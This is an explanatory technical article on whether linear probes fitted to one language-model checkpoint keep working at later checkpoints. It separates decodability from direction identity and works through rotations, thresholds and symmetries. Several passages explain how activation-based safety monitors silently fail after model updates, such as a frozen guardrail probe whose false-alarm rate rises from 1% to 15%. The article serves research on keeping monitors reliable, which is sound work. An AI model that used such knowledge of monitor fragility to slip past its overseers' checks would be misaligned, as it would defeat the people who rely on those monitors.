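# Concept readability and direction identity across language model training checkpoints

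## What are the two claims, and how does a linear probe work?

A language model processes text by turning it into lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one such property, or concept, from an activation by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. Researchers fit probes to copies of a model saved at different points in its training. When they report that a concept is readable at every point, they may mean that some probe works on each copy, possibly a different one each time, or that the same probe works on all of them. The second claim is much stronger and can be false even when the first is true.

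*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives an example. Dingeto fitted probes to a small language model and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes had decayed to near chance in all three runs. Dingeto then used about 7,000 pairs of activations, without labels, to fit an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) from the new activations to the old. With this map, the old probes regained their original performance. A linear probe applied after an affine map is itself a linear probe. If the map sends x to Ax + c, then w·(Ax + c) + b equals (Aᵀw)·x + (w·c + b), which is again a weighted sum plus an offset. The content was therefore still readable by a linear probe in the later model, but with different weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this more directly on larger models by fitting new probes after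 an update. Over 42 comparisons, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the performance that the old probes had lost.

### Activations, training stages and checkpoints

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, so each token position has a running sum, a vector called the residual stream. Most of the probes discussed here read this vector after one chosen layer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in which the vector has between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates.

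A prompt has many tokens, so an experimenter must also choose which positions to read. Duan reads the last token of the prompt, while Tsatsos averages over the last eight. Either choice is reasonable, but a comparison between two stages of training must use the same one for both, so that a change in the measurement isn't mixed with a change in the model.

Language models are trained in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, which produces a base model. Developers sometimes divide this phase further. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the base training of OLMo 3 consists of pretraining proper, midtraining and an extension to longer inputs. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning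 (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Next comes direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point during training. Studying how a concept develops takes a series of checkpoints, and much of the work relies on a few open model families. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All its sizes saw the same data in the same order, which makes them easy to compare (*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, 2025). The research institute Ai2 releases its OLMo models with training recipes and intermediate checkpoints, including checkpoints from the stages of post-training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates,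 Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints from the start of OLMo-2 1B's training, one every 1,000 steps. Apertus, a multilingual family, also has a series of checkpoints. Public checkpoints need some checking. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia because of duplicate weights.

### How to fit and score a probe

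Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests is a typical one. Its training data come from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, so that killing a Python process sits on one side and killing a person on the other. The procedure is short:

1. Run each prompt through the model and record its activation at the chosen layer.
2. Standardise each coordinate, which means shifting and rescaling it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training prompts. Otherwise the coordinates with the largest numbers would count for too much.
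3. Find a weight vector w and an offset b by logistic regression.

Logistic regression treats 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) as the probability that the example x has the concept. It picks the w and b that make the true labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The fitted probe then scores each example with w·x + b. The sign of the score determines which side of a flat boundary the example is on, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. If language model training moves an activation at right angles to w, the score does not change.

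The probe also includes the means and standard deviations from step 2, so applying it unchanged to another checkpoint means using those same values.

A simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to take the mean activation of the examples that have the concept and subtract the mean of those that lack it. This mean-difference direction usually differs somewhat from the logistic-regression vector, because the regression also depends on how the examples spread around their means. Papers call both "directions", so it helps to check which one a given angle refers to.

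Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two positives score 2.1 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.9 and −1.0. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, which, unlike guessing, can be fixed by flipping the sign of w. AUC doesn't use a threshold, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

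The test examples have to be new to the probe, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred prompts, a probe can separate its own training examples for almost any labels. Tsatsos goes further and tests each probe on types of prompt absent from its training data.

Fitting a probe takes little computing, but each new fit needs labelled examples, fresh activations and validation. Reusing an old probe avoids repeating that work whenever a model changes. Models change often, and each of Tsatsos's four base models had at least two successors within months. Companies that run a probe as a safety monitor also fine-tune and compress the model underneath it, although the monitor relies on what Duan calls an "implicit contract" that the representation it reads will not change. A probe that carries over lets auditors study a base model once and apply the result to its descendants. It also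 helps researchers who study training itself, because a probe refitted at every checkpoint may measure something slightly different each time.

### The two claims in symbols

Let s and t be two checkpoints of one model. A probe fitted on activations from s has a weight vector w_s and an offset b_s, and S(s,t) is its score on test examples whose activations come from t. The score can be AUC, accuracy or any other measure for which higher is better, as long as the measure, layer, token position and test examples stay the same throughout. Ten checkpoints give a ten-by-ten table of scores, with the fresh probes on the diagonal and the frozen ones everywhere else.

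**Decodability** at checkpoint t is S(t,t). The claim that a concept is readable throughout training means that every entry on the diagonal of S is high. Decodability can change substantially during training. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used a million labelled examples to probe OLMo-3 7B for truth. The error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining and 0.111 in the released base model. These figures don't show whether the probe from step 10,000 would have worked on the released model.

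**Direction identity** is the claim that the same weight vector reads the concept at both checkpoints. It concerns S(s,t) for s ≠ t and the angle θ between the two fitted vectors, where cos θ = (w_s·w_t)/(‖w_s‖‖w_t‖). A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The **transfer gap** is S(t,t) − S(s,t), the amount by which a fresh probe beats the frozen one at the later checkpoint.

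It matters that the comparison is with S(t,t) rather than with S(s,s), the frozen probe's score back where it came from. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model through reinforcement learning on code. Their probe had to recover, from the activation, which of several tasks the prompt had paired with a given name. A probe frozen at the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, a loss of 0.150. But a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell as well, to 0.792. The full loss therefore splits in two:

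S(s,s) − S(s,t) = [S(s,s) − S(t,t)] + [S(t,t) − S(s,t)]

0.150 = 0.072 + 0.078

The 0.078 is the transfer gap. The other 0.072 is a fall in decodability, which refitting the probe would not have avoided. Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly warn against treating the two parts as lost information and rotated geometry, because information can survive in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

A gap can also appear while the frozen probe's score improves. For example, a probe might score 0.80 at its own checkpoint and 0.85 at a later one, where a fresh probe scores 0.95. The gap at the later checkpoint is 0.10, which the frozen probe's score alone doesn't show.

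### An example in two dimensions

A concept can stay readable at two checkpoints while the probe's direction changes completely, as an example with two coordinates shows. Of four test examples, two have the concept (P1, P2) and two don't (N1, N2). At the first checkpoint, the x-coordinate separates the classes, and the fitted probe is w = (1, 0) with offset 0, so its score is x. At the second checkpoint, the y-coordinate separates them, and a newly fitted probe is w = (0, 1).

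| Example | First checkpoint | Old probe's score | Second checkpoint | Old probe's score | Fresh probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| P2 | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| N1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| N2 | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |

Each fresh probe has an AUC of 1 at its own checkpoint. At the second checkpoint, the old probe gives one positive and one negative a score of 1, and the other two a score of −1. Of the four positive–negative pairs, it ranks one correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on two. Ties count half, so its AUC is 0.5. The transfer gap is 0.5, and the angle between the two weight vectors is 90°.

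Here, training has swapped the two coordinates of every example. No information is lost, because swapping them back would undo the change. Real activations move in messier ways and rarely this far.

### Four meanings of "the same direction"

When a paper reports that a concept keeps the same direction from one checkpoint to another, the claim could mean at least four things. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

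**The fitted vectors are parallel.** This claim is only about geometry. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the stages of OLMo. The cosines among the SFT, DPO and final reasoning versions were at least 0.998, an angle of under 4°. Between the base model and those versions, the cosine was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or about 44° and 34°. Whether 0.72 counts as "the same" depends on what it is compared with. It is far from 1, but two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

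**The old vector still ranks examples correctly.** This follows if the vectors are parallel, in the same coordinates and pointing the same way, because the two probes' scores then differ only by a positive factor and a constant. But the old vector can also rank examples correctly when the vectors are not parallel, so an angle alone is poor evidence that a probe has failed. For example, if the positives sit close to (1, 1) at the later checkpoint and the negatives close to (−1, −1), the mean-difference direction is now 45° from the x-axis, yet a probe that reads only x still ranks everything perfectly. Tsatsos found something similar in real models. Instruction tuning and distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning) rotated the mean-difference direction for harmful prompts by 17° to 35°, but the AUC of the unchanged probes on XSTest moved by no more than 0.027 either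 way.

**The old vector and its old threshold still give the right decisions.** A monitor has to flag each input or let it pass, so the offset matters too. If we add 3 to every x-coordinate at the first checkpoint of the example, the positives score 4 and the negatives 2. The fresh weight vector is parallel to the old one and the ranking is perfect, but the old threshold of 0 flags all four examples. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this kind of failure on updates between publicly released models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each threshold to flag about 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in the updated model. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC, which measures only the ranking, changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18, so it would not have revealed the failure.

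**Adding the old vector still changes behaviour in the same way.** Steering adds a vector v to the residual stream while the model generates text, for instance by replacing the activation h with h + c·μ·v/‖v‖, where μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer and c sets the strength. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with mean-difference directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy, extracted from a series of OLMo-3 checkpoints. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their counterparts from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70°, but still pushed the finished assistant towards the trait. Vectors from later checkpoints generally had a stronger effect, so the claim holds for the kind of effect, not its size.

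Ranking and thresholds depend on where the examples lie along a vector, whereas steering depends on how the later layers respond to moving an activation along it. A vector can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so steering is not simply a stricter test than the other three.

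## How can a concept stay readable while an old probe stops reading it?

Swapping two coordinates breaks an old probe without destroying any information, and many other changes to a model do the same. Suppose that further training turns each activation h at some layer into

h′ = Ah + b

where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every input. Suppose also that A is invertible, meaning that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. Then h = A⁻¹(h′ − b). A probe from the old checkpoint has weights w and an offset c (b now stands for the shift), so its score on an old activation is w·h + c. Substituting for h gives

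w·h + c = (A⁻ᵀw)·h′ + c − (A⁻ᵀw)·b

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The right-hand side is a linear probe for the new checkpoint, with weights w′ = A⁻ᵀw and offset c′ = c − w′·b. It gives every example exactly the score that the old probe gave it before, so AUC, accuracy and error rates all match. The argument also runs backwards, from new probes to old ones, so neither checkpoint has a better best probe than the other. Decodability stays the same.

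The old probe, applied unchanged to the new activations, computes something else:

w·h′ + c = (Aᵀw)·h + w·b + c

The old probe, with weights w, ranks the new activations just as a probe with weights Aᵀw would have ranked the old ones. If Aᵀw points in a direction unrelated to the concept, the old probe performs at chance. In the swap, w is (1, 0) and Aᵀw is (0, 1), which picks out the coordinate that did not separate the classes at the first checkpoint.

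A refitted probe may not match w′ exactly. If training halves a coordinate, the matching probe needs twice the weight on it, and logistic regression penalises large weights. The mean-difference direction also changes differently from the probe's weights. If the old difference between the class means is δ, the new one is Aδ, whereas the matching probe's weights are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ. The two rules agree when A is a rotation but can disagree otherwise, so two papers could report different angles for the same change in a model. Training also need not apply one affine map to all inputs, though Dingeto's repaired probes are evidence that such a map can be a good approximation.

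### Shifts, rotations, stretches and losses

A translation adds the same vector b to every activation. The fresh probe keeps the old weights w and needs only a new offset. The old probe's scores all change by w·b, so it still ranks examples in the same order, but its threshold may no longer separate positives from negatives well. Suppose the scores of negative examples are normally distributed and the threshold flags 1% of them. If a translation raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9%. Under the same assumption, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would produce the jump to about 15% in Shire and Kim's worst case.

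A rotation doesn't change the lengths of activations or the angles between them. Because A⁻ᵀ = A for a rotation, the fresh probe's weight vector turns with the activations and works as well as before. The old vector doesn't turn, so its ranking and threshold both become less accurate, by an amount that depends on the angle between the two vectors.

Stretching multiplies activations by a factor that can differ between directions. If the factor is the same in every direction, the old probe still ranks examples in the same order, but its scores grow relative to the offset and examples can cross the threshold. Uneven stretching can do more damage, because many probes subtract one coordinate from another. For example, suppose coordinate x carries the concept plus a large disturbance, such as an effect of prompt length, and coordinate y carries only the disturbance. The probe x − y cancels the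 disturbance. If the class means are 3 apart in x, with a standard deviation of 3 from the disturbance and 1 from other noise, this probe has an AUC of 0.98. If training then doubles y, the old probe subtracts the disturbance twice, and its AUC falls to 0.75. A threshold that flagged 1% of negatives now flags 23%. The fresh probe, x − y/2, restores the AUC to 0.98.

The old and fresh weight vectors in this example are only 18° apart. The mean-difference direction lies along x both before and after, so someone who measured only that direction would conclude that the concept had not changed.

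Unlike the other three changes, loss of signal can't be fixed by refitting the probe. The class means may move closer together relative to the spread, or A may flatten some directions to zero. Flattening is harmless if the probe did not need those directions. A perfect replacement for the old probe w exists if and only if some w′ satisfies Aᵀw′ = w. If the means of two bell-shaped classes move from 3 standard deviations apart to 1, the best probe's AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.76. The old probe's AUC can drop by just as much with no transfer gap, because a fresh probe does no better.

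The change in the threshold's error rates depends on which class moved. If the positives moved towards the negatives, a threshold set for 1% false alarms still gives 1%, but it catches 9% of positives instead of 75%. A check on harmless inputs alone would miss this failure.

### How much does an angle cost?

For two round clouds of activations, the cost of a rotation has a simple formula. Let each class be Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction) with a standard deviation of 1, and let the means be d′ apart. Along the line between the means, a random positive scores d′ higher than a random negative on average. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, because two independent sources of noise add up. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

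AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A vector at an angle θ to the line picks up only d′cos θ of the separation, and the noise along it is still 1 because the clouds are round. Its AUC is Φ(d′cos θ/√2).

Suppose d′ = 3 and the positive and negative means are at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the old probe reads x. Rotating everything by 60° about the origin moves the means to (0.75, 1.30) and (−0.75, −1.30). They are now 1.5 apart along x, which the old probe still reads, so its AUC is Φ(1.06), or 0.86. A fresh probe with weights (0.5, 0.87) recovers the full separation of 3. The table gives the old probe's results at several angles, with a threshold that flags 1% of negatives before the rotation.

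| Rotation | Separation along the old vector | AUC | Share of negatives flagged | Share of positives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% |
| 30° | 2.60 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 68% |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.86 | 5.7% | 47% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 20% | 20% |

Small rotations lower the AUC only slightly, because the cosine is nearly flat close to 0°. This helps explain how Tsatsos's probes could still work after rotations of 17° to 35°. The threshold is more sensitive to rotation. At 30°, the AUC has barely changed, but false alarms have risen by two-thirds. Past 90°, the old probe ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly, and at 180° its AUC is 0.02.

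The table applies to rotations about the midpoint between the classes. If the midpoint is far from the origin, a rotation about the origin also moves the midpoint, which adds a translation and a further error in the threshold. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random rotation would leave almost any vector close to 90° from its original direction, so an old probe's accuracy would be near chance.

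Real clouds are not round. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a probe's success depends on the noise along its vector as well as on the signal. If both classes have the covariance matrix Σ (which records the spread in every direction) and their means differ by δ, the separation along w is

w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

The best possible vector is Σ⁻¹δ. The stretching example showed how an 18° angle can substantially lower AUC when the old vector picks up a noisy direction. A much larger angle can also do little harm. Let the means differ by 3 along x, with a standard deviation of 1 along x and only 0.2 along y. A vector 60° away from x picks up half of the signal, but so little noise that its AUC is 0.98, compared with 0.86 for round clouds. The angle between the vectors predicts AUC only after the space is rescaled to make the clouds round. Few papers report this rescaled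 angle, and the ordinary angle can't replace it.

### Why training may leave directions free to move

Training updates the later layers together with the layer that the probe reads, but it does nothing to keep the probe working, because the probe is not part of the model. If the probed layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the model computes the same function as before, with the same loss.

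*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this freedom in a two-layer linear network. The network turns an input x into a hidden activation h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. The hidden activation becomes Qh, which is the affine map above with A = Q and b = 0. Each row of W₂ reads h as a probe does, and it changes from w to Q⁻ᵀw, the same rule as for a fresh probe.

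Braun and colleagues simulated a small network with 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs to see what happens to a decoder that doesn't adapt. They fitted a linear decoder to predict the task's targets from the hidden activations. Then they took the network on a random walk of 100 steps through weight settings that solve the task equally well. For the less constrained solutions, each step added noise to both weight matrices and used gradient descent to return to a solution. The decoder's error rose quickly, even though the network's output weights, W₂, still produced the task's answer from the hidden activations throughout the walk.

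Among the solutions with the smallest weights, Q can still vary, but only as a rotation or a reflection. Either one preserves the similarity between any two hidden activations, so a method that compares these similarities would detect no change, even though the frozen decoder degrades.

Nonlinear networks have fewer exact symmetries of this kind, but their hidden activations can still change considerably without changing their predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then changed its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 images, laid out together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image. Together, these results show that equivalent solutions exist and that moving among them breaks a decoder, but not that ordinary training moves among them, since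 the analysis assumes no particular learning algorithm.

A similar effect occurs in brains, and Braun and colleagues discuss it as one implication of their analysis. Neuroscientists use the term representational drift when neural activity for a familiar task changes over days or weeks while behaviour stays steady. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analyses recordings from the parietal cortex of mice that had already learned to run a virtual maze. In the original experiment, 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning had changed that tuning within two weeks. A linear decoder fitted on one day could recover the animal's position, speed and heading on that day, but it did worse on other days the further they were from the day it was fitted.

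Rule and colleagues also fitted single decoders to several days at once. These did slightly worse than decoders fitted to each day, but much better than they would have if the drift had been random. So a fixed decoder may work across days even if one fitted to a single day fails on the others. In the round-cloud example above, if training rotates the concept by 90°, the old probe's AUC falls to 0.50, but a vector halfway between the old and new directions has an AUC of 0.93 at both checkpoints. A frozen probe tests only one vector, and another may work better across checkpoints.

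In the mouse data, drift lay mostly along directions of ordinary noise, but it overlapped with the coding directions more than chance would predict. This contradicts the theory that drift happens only in directions that don't affect the readout. Changing the decoder's weights by roughly 12% to 25% per session recovered most of the lost accuracy. Drift can also differ between variables in the same brain area. In *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, classifiers from the first day lost less accuracy for the context and outcome of a trial than for the animal's motor choice.

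Researchers still disagree about what causes drift in brains. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* lists three possible causes: noisy learning among equivalent solutions, slow regularisation and the continual storage of new memories. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes that changes in how readily neurons fire could make an experimenter's decoder fail while the brain's own readout stays stable. The mouse results are an analogy for language models, not evidence about them, though researchers can record every coordinate of a model's activation instead of a sample of neurons.

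Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a known source of such movement in artificial networks. It updates the weights from a few examples at a time, so its steps are noisy even after the loss has settled. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) splits this noise into two parts. When a noisy step raises the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back. Steps along the set of equally good solutions are not corrected, so they add up to a random walk that slowly rotates the hidden activations. Activations drift more slowly for inputs that appear often in training.

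*Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) showed for several architectures and learning rules that inputs a network has learned to ignore can also drive the rotation. In three of the four networks, the drift per step scales with the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cuts the drift to an eighth. These theories cover networks that have finished learning, with small learning rates and a fixed stream of data. During pretraining, a language model's activations may also change because it is still learning new things.

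### How much of this freedom does a transformer have?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have exact rotational symmetries. *ARO* (2026) describes one that covers the whole residual stream. If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R, and make every matrix that reads from it undo R first, each reading matrix W receives Rx instead of the original activation x and computes WRᵀRx, which is Wx. The normalisation step between layers, RMSNorm, divides an activation by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation doesn't change. The output is therefore identical for every input, but an old probe of the stream fails if R turns the concept's direction away from the probe's.

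This symmetry is narrower than the one in the linear network. All the layers write to one residual stream, so they have to share a rotation. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes the rotations in such transformers as acting jointly across neighbouring blocks. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) lists bias terms, tied parameters and LayerNorm (an alternative to RMSNorm) among the things that restrict or break continuous symmetries. The symmetry is broader inside an attention head, the component that moves information between token positions. According to *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026), any invertible matrix can be inserted, along with its inverse, between a head's value and output weights without changing the result. The value vectors that a probe reads could therefore be stretched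 as well as rotated.

A symmetry permits movement but does not cause it. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy loss surface shaped like a circular valley, where every point on the floor is equally good. SGD with momentum, started at rest, moves straight to the nearest part of the floor without travelling around the circle. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, approaches at a different angle because it scales the step for each weight separately, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates.

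The same dependence appears in real transformers. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that Adam separates two rotationally equivalent models, starting at the first step. The drift theory for plain SGD may therefore not carry over to language models. It is an open question whether Adam's preferred axes steady a concept direction or help to move it.

### Does the output layer hold directions in place?

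*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that the transformer architecture itself keeps concepts in fixed places. Transformers pass information through linear maps, such as the unembedding, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every possible next token. If the model reads a feature, such as whether a text is about France, through such a map, the reading is w_f·h, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h. The weights w_f depend only on the feature and the map, so any two contexts that need the same reading must have the same value of w_f·h, however much their activations differ in other directions. The paper concludes that the information about the feature lies in one subspace that all contexts share.

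In one test, a nonlinear network replaced the linear output layer of a small transformer trained on modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy. A linear probe succeeded in runs where the model arranged its embeddings in a circle, but got only about 20% in runs where it did not. This fits the claim that a linear readout forces a representation to be linearly readable, while a nonlinear readout allows this but does not require it.

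However, the theorem covers different contexts in one model, not different checkpoints. The shared subspace depends on the model's parameters, which training changes. Let W be the linear map and let w_f = Wᵀφ, where φ picks out the feature from the map's outputs. If training transforms the activations by an invertible matrix A and replaces W with WA⁻¹, then w_f becomes A⁻ᵀw_f, which is the same rule as for a fresh probe. The linear interface explains why each checkpoint has a direction to find, but it doesn't imply that the direction stays the same. Saurez and colleagues also exclude features that work through nonlinear gating, such as the rules that determine attention weights.

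*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows how the internal vectors of two models with identical behaviour are related. Let f(x) be the vector that enters the output layer and g(y) the output vector of token y. The next-token probabilities depend only on the products of f(x) with the differences g(y) − g(y₀), where y₀ is any reference token. Suppose that two models give identical probabilities, that their vectors f(x) have the same number of dimensions, and that both the vectors f(x) and these differences span the whole space (the diversity condition). Then the two models' vectors f(x) are equal up to an invertible linear map, and their output vectors differ by the matching inverse. Under suitable conditions, a linear property that holds in one model also holds in the other, so a concept can stay linearly readable even if its direction changes.

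If the output vectors are frozen and the predictions stay the same, f(x) cannot change at all. Its products with the output vectors must stay the same for every token, and the differences between those vectors span the space. Every direction at the output layer therefore stays in place. But further training is usually meant to change the predictions. The result also applies only to the last layer, and many probes read earlier ones. A frozen output layer constrains the part of an earlier layer's output that reaches it directly through the residual stream. Other signals only carry information between inner layers, and those layers can change together.

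*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows that fixing a model's input and output weights can keep some directions in place across training runs, but not all. McCann trained a tiny transformer to process strings of brackets, then trained four more with the first one's input and output weights copied in and frozen, and tested mean-difference steering vectors from the first model in the other four. A vector for nesting depth, which one of the frozen output matrices reads directly, worked almost exactly as well as in the first model. A vector for stopping the model from classifying a string as invalid needed about four times the strength. A vector for an internal signal about closing brackets reduced accuracy in the other models at a strength that had no effect in the first.

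None of three steering vectors transferred properly between separately trained copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which share no weights. The vectors disturbed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the outputs of the model they came from. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure records only the size of the disturbance, so it does not show that the effect changed sign.

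These comparisons are between models from different training runs, which have less in common than two checkpoints of one run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M run using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. The autoencoder explained 91% of the variance at the checkpoint it was trained on, but did worse than predicting the average activation at the other. Applying a single fitted rotation raised the explained variance there to 73%. The output layer had not kept this representation from rotating, at least at the middle layer that McCann tested. This is one pair of checkpoints in a small model, but it suggests that rotation within a single run can be large enough to matter.

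## How can the two claims be tested separately?

McCann compared only two checkpoints of a training run. To separate the two claims over a whole run, an experimenter needs to fit a probe at every checkpoint and test it at every checkpoint. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts and labels, and split them once into training and test sets. Every checkpoint uses the same split.
2. Choose the layer, the token position and the format of the input.
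3. Run all the prompts through each checkpoint and record their activations.
4. At each checkpoint, fit a probe to the training prompts, using the same method and the same rule for setting the penalty on large weights.
5. Score every probe on the test prompts' activations from every checkpoint. The score of the probe from s on checkpoint t goes in row s, column t.

A frozen probe, like a fresh one, needs to be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it. A prompt's activation at a later checkpoint may still resemble the activation used to fit the probe, so testing on the same prompts could make transfer look better than it is.

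The input format can change by accident when a series runs from a base model to an assistant. Assistants normally take input in a chat template, which is standard text that marks who is speaking, and base models don't. Tsatsos gives every model raw text, which keeps the input constant but runs the assistants outside their usual format. In three of the updates that Shire and Kim tested, the formatted prompt changed along with the weights. Llama 3.1, for example, adds a default system message that Llama 3 lacks, so a change in the probe's scores could come from the prompt or the weights. Hardware seems to matter much less. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the share of harmless prompts flagged changed by less than 0.3% of its value.

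The result can depend on the layer and token position. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied probes from base models to their post-trained versions. At the last position of the prompt, the probes' shortfall grew with depth, so a study of a lower layer would have found a smaller one. In the upper third of the network, the shortfall averaged 0.7 to 1.9 d′ (the separation between classes, in standard deviations) on texts labelled by authorship.

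The choice of layer can also easily favour one checkpoint. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, followed 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B at layer 15, which had the highest AUC in the final assistant. Shire and Kim chose their layer on the older model of each pair. Both rules are defensible, but each favours the checkpoint used to choose the layer, so the matrix is worth repeating at a few other layers.

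### Reading the matrix

Suppose that three checkpoints give the following AUCs (the numbers are invented).

| Probe fitted at | Tested on early | Tested on middle | Tested on late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Middle | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Late | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The diagonal scores measure decodability. Fresh probes can read the concept at all three checkpoints, and they score higher at later ones. Comparing scores within a column gives the transfer gaps. At the late checkpoint, the fresh probe scores 0.95, which is 0.07 higher than the middle probe and 0.40 higher than the early one. The early probe's vector had therefore become nearly useless by the end, even though the concept was still readable, while the middle probe's vector still mostly worked.

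The entries below the diagonal test late probes on earlier activations, which helps show whether the final direction already carried the concept before training finished. The two halves of the matrix may differ. For example, if an early probe relies on a cue that later training removes, and a late probe relies on one that was present throughout, the late probe works on the early checkpoint but the early probe fails on the late one.

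*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) contains a matrix of this kind for Apertus-8B, with probes from earlier checkpoints tested on later ones. The probes predict task performance and are not linear concept probes, but the layout is the same. The probe from step 400,000 had an AUC of 0.74 at the final checkpoint, step 2,627,000. Judging that result requires comparing it with the AUC of a probe fitted at the final checkpoint.

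Comparing a frozen probe with chance instead can be very misleading. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, filled a matrix with 25 reasoning tasks in place of checkpoints. Their probes read activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicted whether copying an activation into a run that answers directly would lead to the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 587 of the 600 off-diagonal entries were above the chance level of 0.5, which suggests nearly universal transfer. But they averaged only 0.66, compared with 0.84 on the diagonal.

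Another useful row comes from a probe fitted on activations pooled from all the checkpoints. It tests whether any single vector works at every checkpoint, much as Rule and colleagues did with multi-day decoders in mice.

### What must a frozen probe keep?

Shire and Kim keep five things unchanged after an update: the weights, the offset, the layer, the threshold, and the means and standard deviations that standardise the input. The last item is the easiest to forget, because many software pipelines recompute it for each new dataset. With m for the vector of means and σ for the vector of standard deviations, the probe's score is

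w·((h − m)/σ) + b = (w/σ)·h + b − (w/σ)·m

where the division is coordinate by coordinate. The probe's real weights on the raw activation h are therefore w/σ. Recomputing σ at the new checkpoint changes those weights, and recomputing m changes the offset, so the result is no longer the old probe. Shire and Kim accordingly count restandardisation as a repair.

The mistake can hide the changes the experiment is meant to detect. In the earlier stretching example, the probe x − y used y to cancel a disturbance in x, and it got worse when training doubled y. If the experimenter recomputes the standard deviations, the weight on y halves, which turns the old probe into the fresh one, x − y/2, and the matrix shows no transfer gap.

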